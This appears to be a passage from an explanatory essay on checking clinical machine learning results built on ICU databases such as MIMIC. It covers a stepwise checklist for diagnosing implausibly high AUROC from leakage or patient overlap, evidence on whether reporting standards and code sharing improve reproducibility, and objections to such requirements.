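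A reader with access to MIMIC can answer the questions about timestamps and folds by reading the public code. Van de Water and colleagues ask users of YAIB to publish their changes, including any new definitions of clinical concepts, the cohort code, changed preparation and model files, the range of settings tried, and the versions of all underlying packages.

### Checking a suspiciously high AUROC

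An AUROC is suspiciously high only relative to others for the same task and a similar cohort. The quickest check is to see how the simple models did. If logistic regression also scores far above its usual level, the cause is probably something all the models share, such as an easy cohort, a leaked input or a circular label. Ramadan and colleagues' three models, for instance, all reached about 0.97 from the billing codes. If only the flexible models score high, a weak baseline or patient overlap is more likely, as in the chest X-ray benchmark.

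The following order starts with checks that need only the paper and moves toward those that need code or more data:

| Check | Symptom | Fault it points to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Size and death rate of the cohort | a death rate near 2% in an "ICU" study, or nearly every stay in the database included | hospital admissions instead of ICU stays, or no minimum stay |
| 2. Prediction time and gap | the AUROC drops by several hundredths when outcomes start to count a few hours later | credit for patients who were already dying |
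| 3. List of inputs | length of stay, billing codes or an unexplained "severity score" among the top predictors; an AUPRC that has risen much more than the AUROC | input leakage |
| 4. Label | the score collapses without one drug or laboratory value | a label built from the inputs |
| 5. Split | many more rows than patients, no mention of splitting by patient, flexible models far ahead | patient overlap |
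| 6. Precision | a share of true alarms that the prevalence makes impossible | copied or rebalanced records in the test set |
| 7. Deaths in the test set | a lead smaller than its own uncertainty, or dozens of versions tried | chance, or choice of model by test score |
| 8. Baselines | copied scores, or a recurrent network that loses to a plain one | unequal tasks or poor tuning |
| 9. Another hospital | a much larger fall than a locally trained model would explain | overfitting, or real differences between hospitals |

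For the precision check, let $p$ be the prevalence, $r$ the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and $f$ the share of the others whom it flags. The precision must then be

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}$$

and a published figure far above this means that the test set didn't have the stated prevalence.

Suppose a paper reports an AUROC of 0.96 for death in the ICU, predicted at hour 24 from 73,181 stays in MIMIC-IV 2.2, with logistic regression at 0.94. The cohort fails the first check because 73,181 is every ICU stay in that version, so it must include patients who died or left before hour 24. Logistic regression reached 0.861 in YAIB, so whatever raised the scores also helped the simple model, and patient overlap is unlikely to be the main cause. The reader should ask what input the model receives for a patient who died at hour 20, and whether the inputs include the number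 of recorded hours. The remaining checks can wait until the models are rerun on patients still in the ICU at hour 24.

### Whether standards change practice

The evidence on reporting checklists is discouraging, though most of it concerns the 2015 version of TRIPOD. Collins and colleagues cite sixteen reviews, nearly all from 2019 or later, that found key details missing from prediction studies. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, a 2021 review of cancer models, found that reporting still needed to improve six years after the checklist appeared. Some of the papers in such reviews are older than the checklist, and with no comparison group, nobody can tell how much worse reporting would have been without it.

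Checklists may do more when a publisher attaches them to submissions. Kapoor and colleagues cite NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which introduced a checklist in 2019 that recommended but didn't require including the code and data needed to reproduce results. The share of submitted papers that included them rose from about half in 2018 to over 75%. The checklist probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because sharing was already becoming more common in machine learning. Most of those researchers could also share their data freely, unlike hospital researchers.

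*Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than 300 papers from several branches of machine learning. About 13% of the health papers had public code, compared with 37% in computer vision and 50% in language processing. The health figure is close to the 11% among the mortality studies of 2017. Health papers more often reported how much their results varied, at 38% against 17% in computer vision.

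*Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2026) used automatic searches to examine 528 papers from three conferences on machine learning in health and 2,082 from the medical database PubMed, all from 2018 to 2024. Of these papers, 74% relied on private data or shared no code. The share of conference papers that linked to code rose over the period, while the share of PubMed papers that did so stayed below 20% and barely changed. Papers on electronic health records, the category that includes most MIMIC studies, shared code less often than papers on any other topic.

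These figures are approximate. Wu and colleagues searched for links to sites such as GitHub, which can lead to incomplete or unrelated code. When they read 30 papers by hand, 23% shared code, the same as in the search, but half used public data, compared with only a third in the search. The search therefore somewhat overstates the private-data problem but not the code problem.

Wu and colleagues also found that papers with both public data and shared code received on average 110% more citations than papers with neither. This may give authors a selfish reason to share, but it doesn't show that sharing causes citations. Well-known groups and conference papers may be more likely both to share and to be cited. Wu and colleagues note that citation counts for the two sets of papers overlap so much that an individual researcher might not notice a difference.

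### Cost, box-ticking and data-use limits

The most common objection to reporting requirements is the work they take. Kapoor and colleagues concede that another checklist may seem burdensome, but argue that repeated errors across many fields made it necessary. They also dropped items that would apply to only a few studies. Making code run for other researchers takes far more work than completing a checklist. Two editors of a journal issue on predicting children's life outcomes spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of its 12 papers, and succeeded with seven.

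Reporting is less work for researchers who use a shared ICU database, because everyone starts from the same files and several pipelines already exist. Stating the version, the timestamp and the unit of the split takes a few sentences, and researchers have to make those decisions anyway. It is reasonable to expect these statements from every paper, and to require a script that reproduces all the results, which takes more work, only from papers that claim to beat earlier models. Promises to share later are a poor substitute. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share their data on request, and 93% of those authors didn't provide it.

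A second objection is that authors will tick boxes without changing what they do. Wu and colleagues point out that checklists don't help people implement or validate a method, that authors can enter false information, and that many studies reuse unaudited preparation code. This objection is largely right, and many MIMIC studies used diagnosis codes as inputs despite the warning in the documentation. Requiring authors to state when each input became available would not have stopped a determined author, but it would have forced the others to write down a time for the diagnosis codes, and a referee could then have seen the problem without reading the software. Collins and colleagues suggest that authors submit the completed checklist with the page or line where each item appears, which makes empty answers easier to spot.

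Newer standards are hard to apply to older papers. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older PROBAST tool because many of the studies it reviewed had appeared before the version for AI. The reviewers expected that, with the newer version, missing information would dominate the results and hide the studies with demonstrated bias. That is a good reason when a review compares studies. But for someone deciding whether to trust one model, missing information about how the researchers split the data is a reason to wait for more evidence.

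The last objection is that researchers can't legally publish the table they trained a model on, because it contains MIMIC records. But they can publish the extraction code and the identifiers of the stays in each part of the split, which are useless to anyone without access to the database. PhysioNet can also host a derived dataset under the same conditions as the original, as it does for the CareVue subset of MIMIC-III.

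Van de Water and colleagues supply prepared versions of the small public samples of MIMIC-III and eICU, so readers without access to the full databases can run their pipeline. The MIMIC-III sample has 100 stays and only one case of sepsis under their definition, so it can show that the code runs but not that the results are right. Kapoor and colleagues suggest artificial data for the same purpose. Wu and colleagues object that artificial records leave out rare diseases and unusual combinations of treatments. That flaw is serious when the data are used to train a model, but minor when they are used to test whether a script works.

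Results from private hospital data are the hardest to check, because outsiders cannot see the records or, in most papers, the code. Researchers who use such data can also run their complete pipeline on MIMIC-IV or eICU and publish that version, so that outsiders can examine every step except the part that depends on the hospital's own tables.
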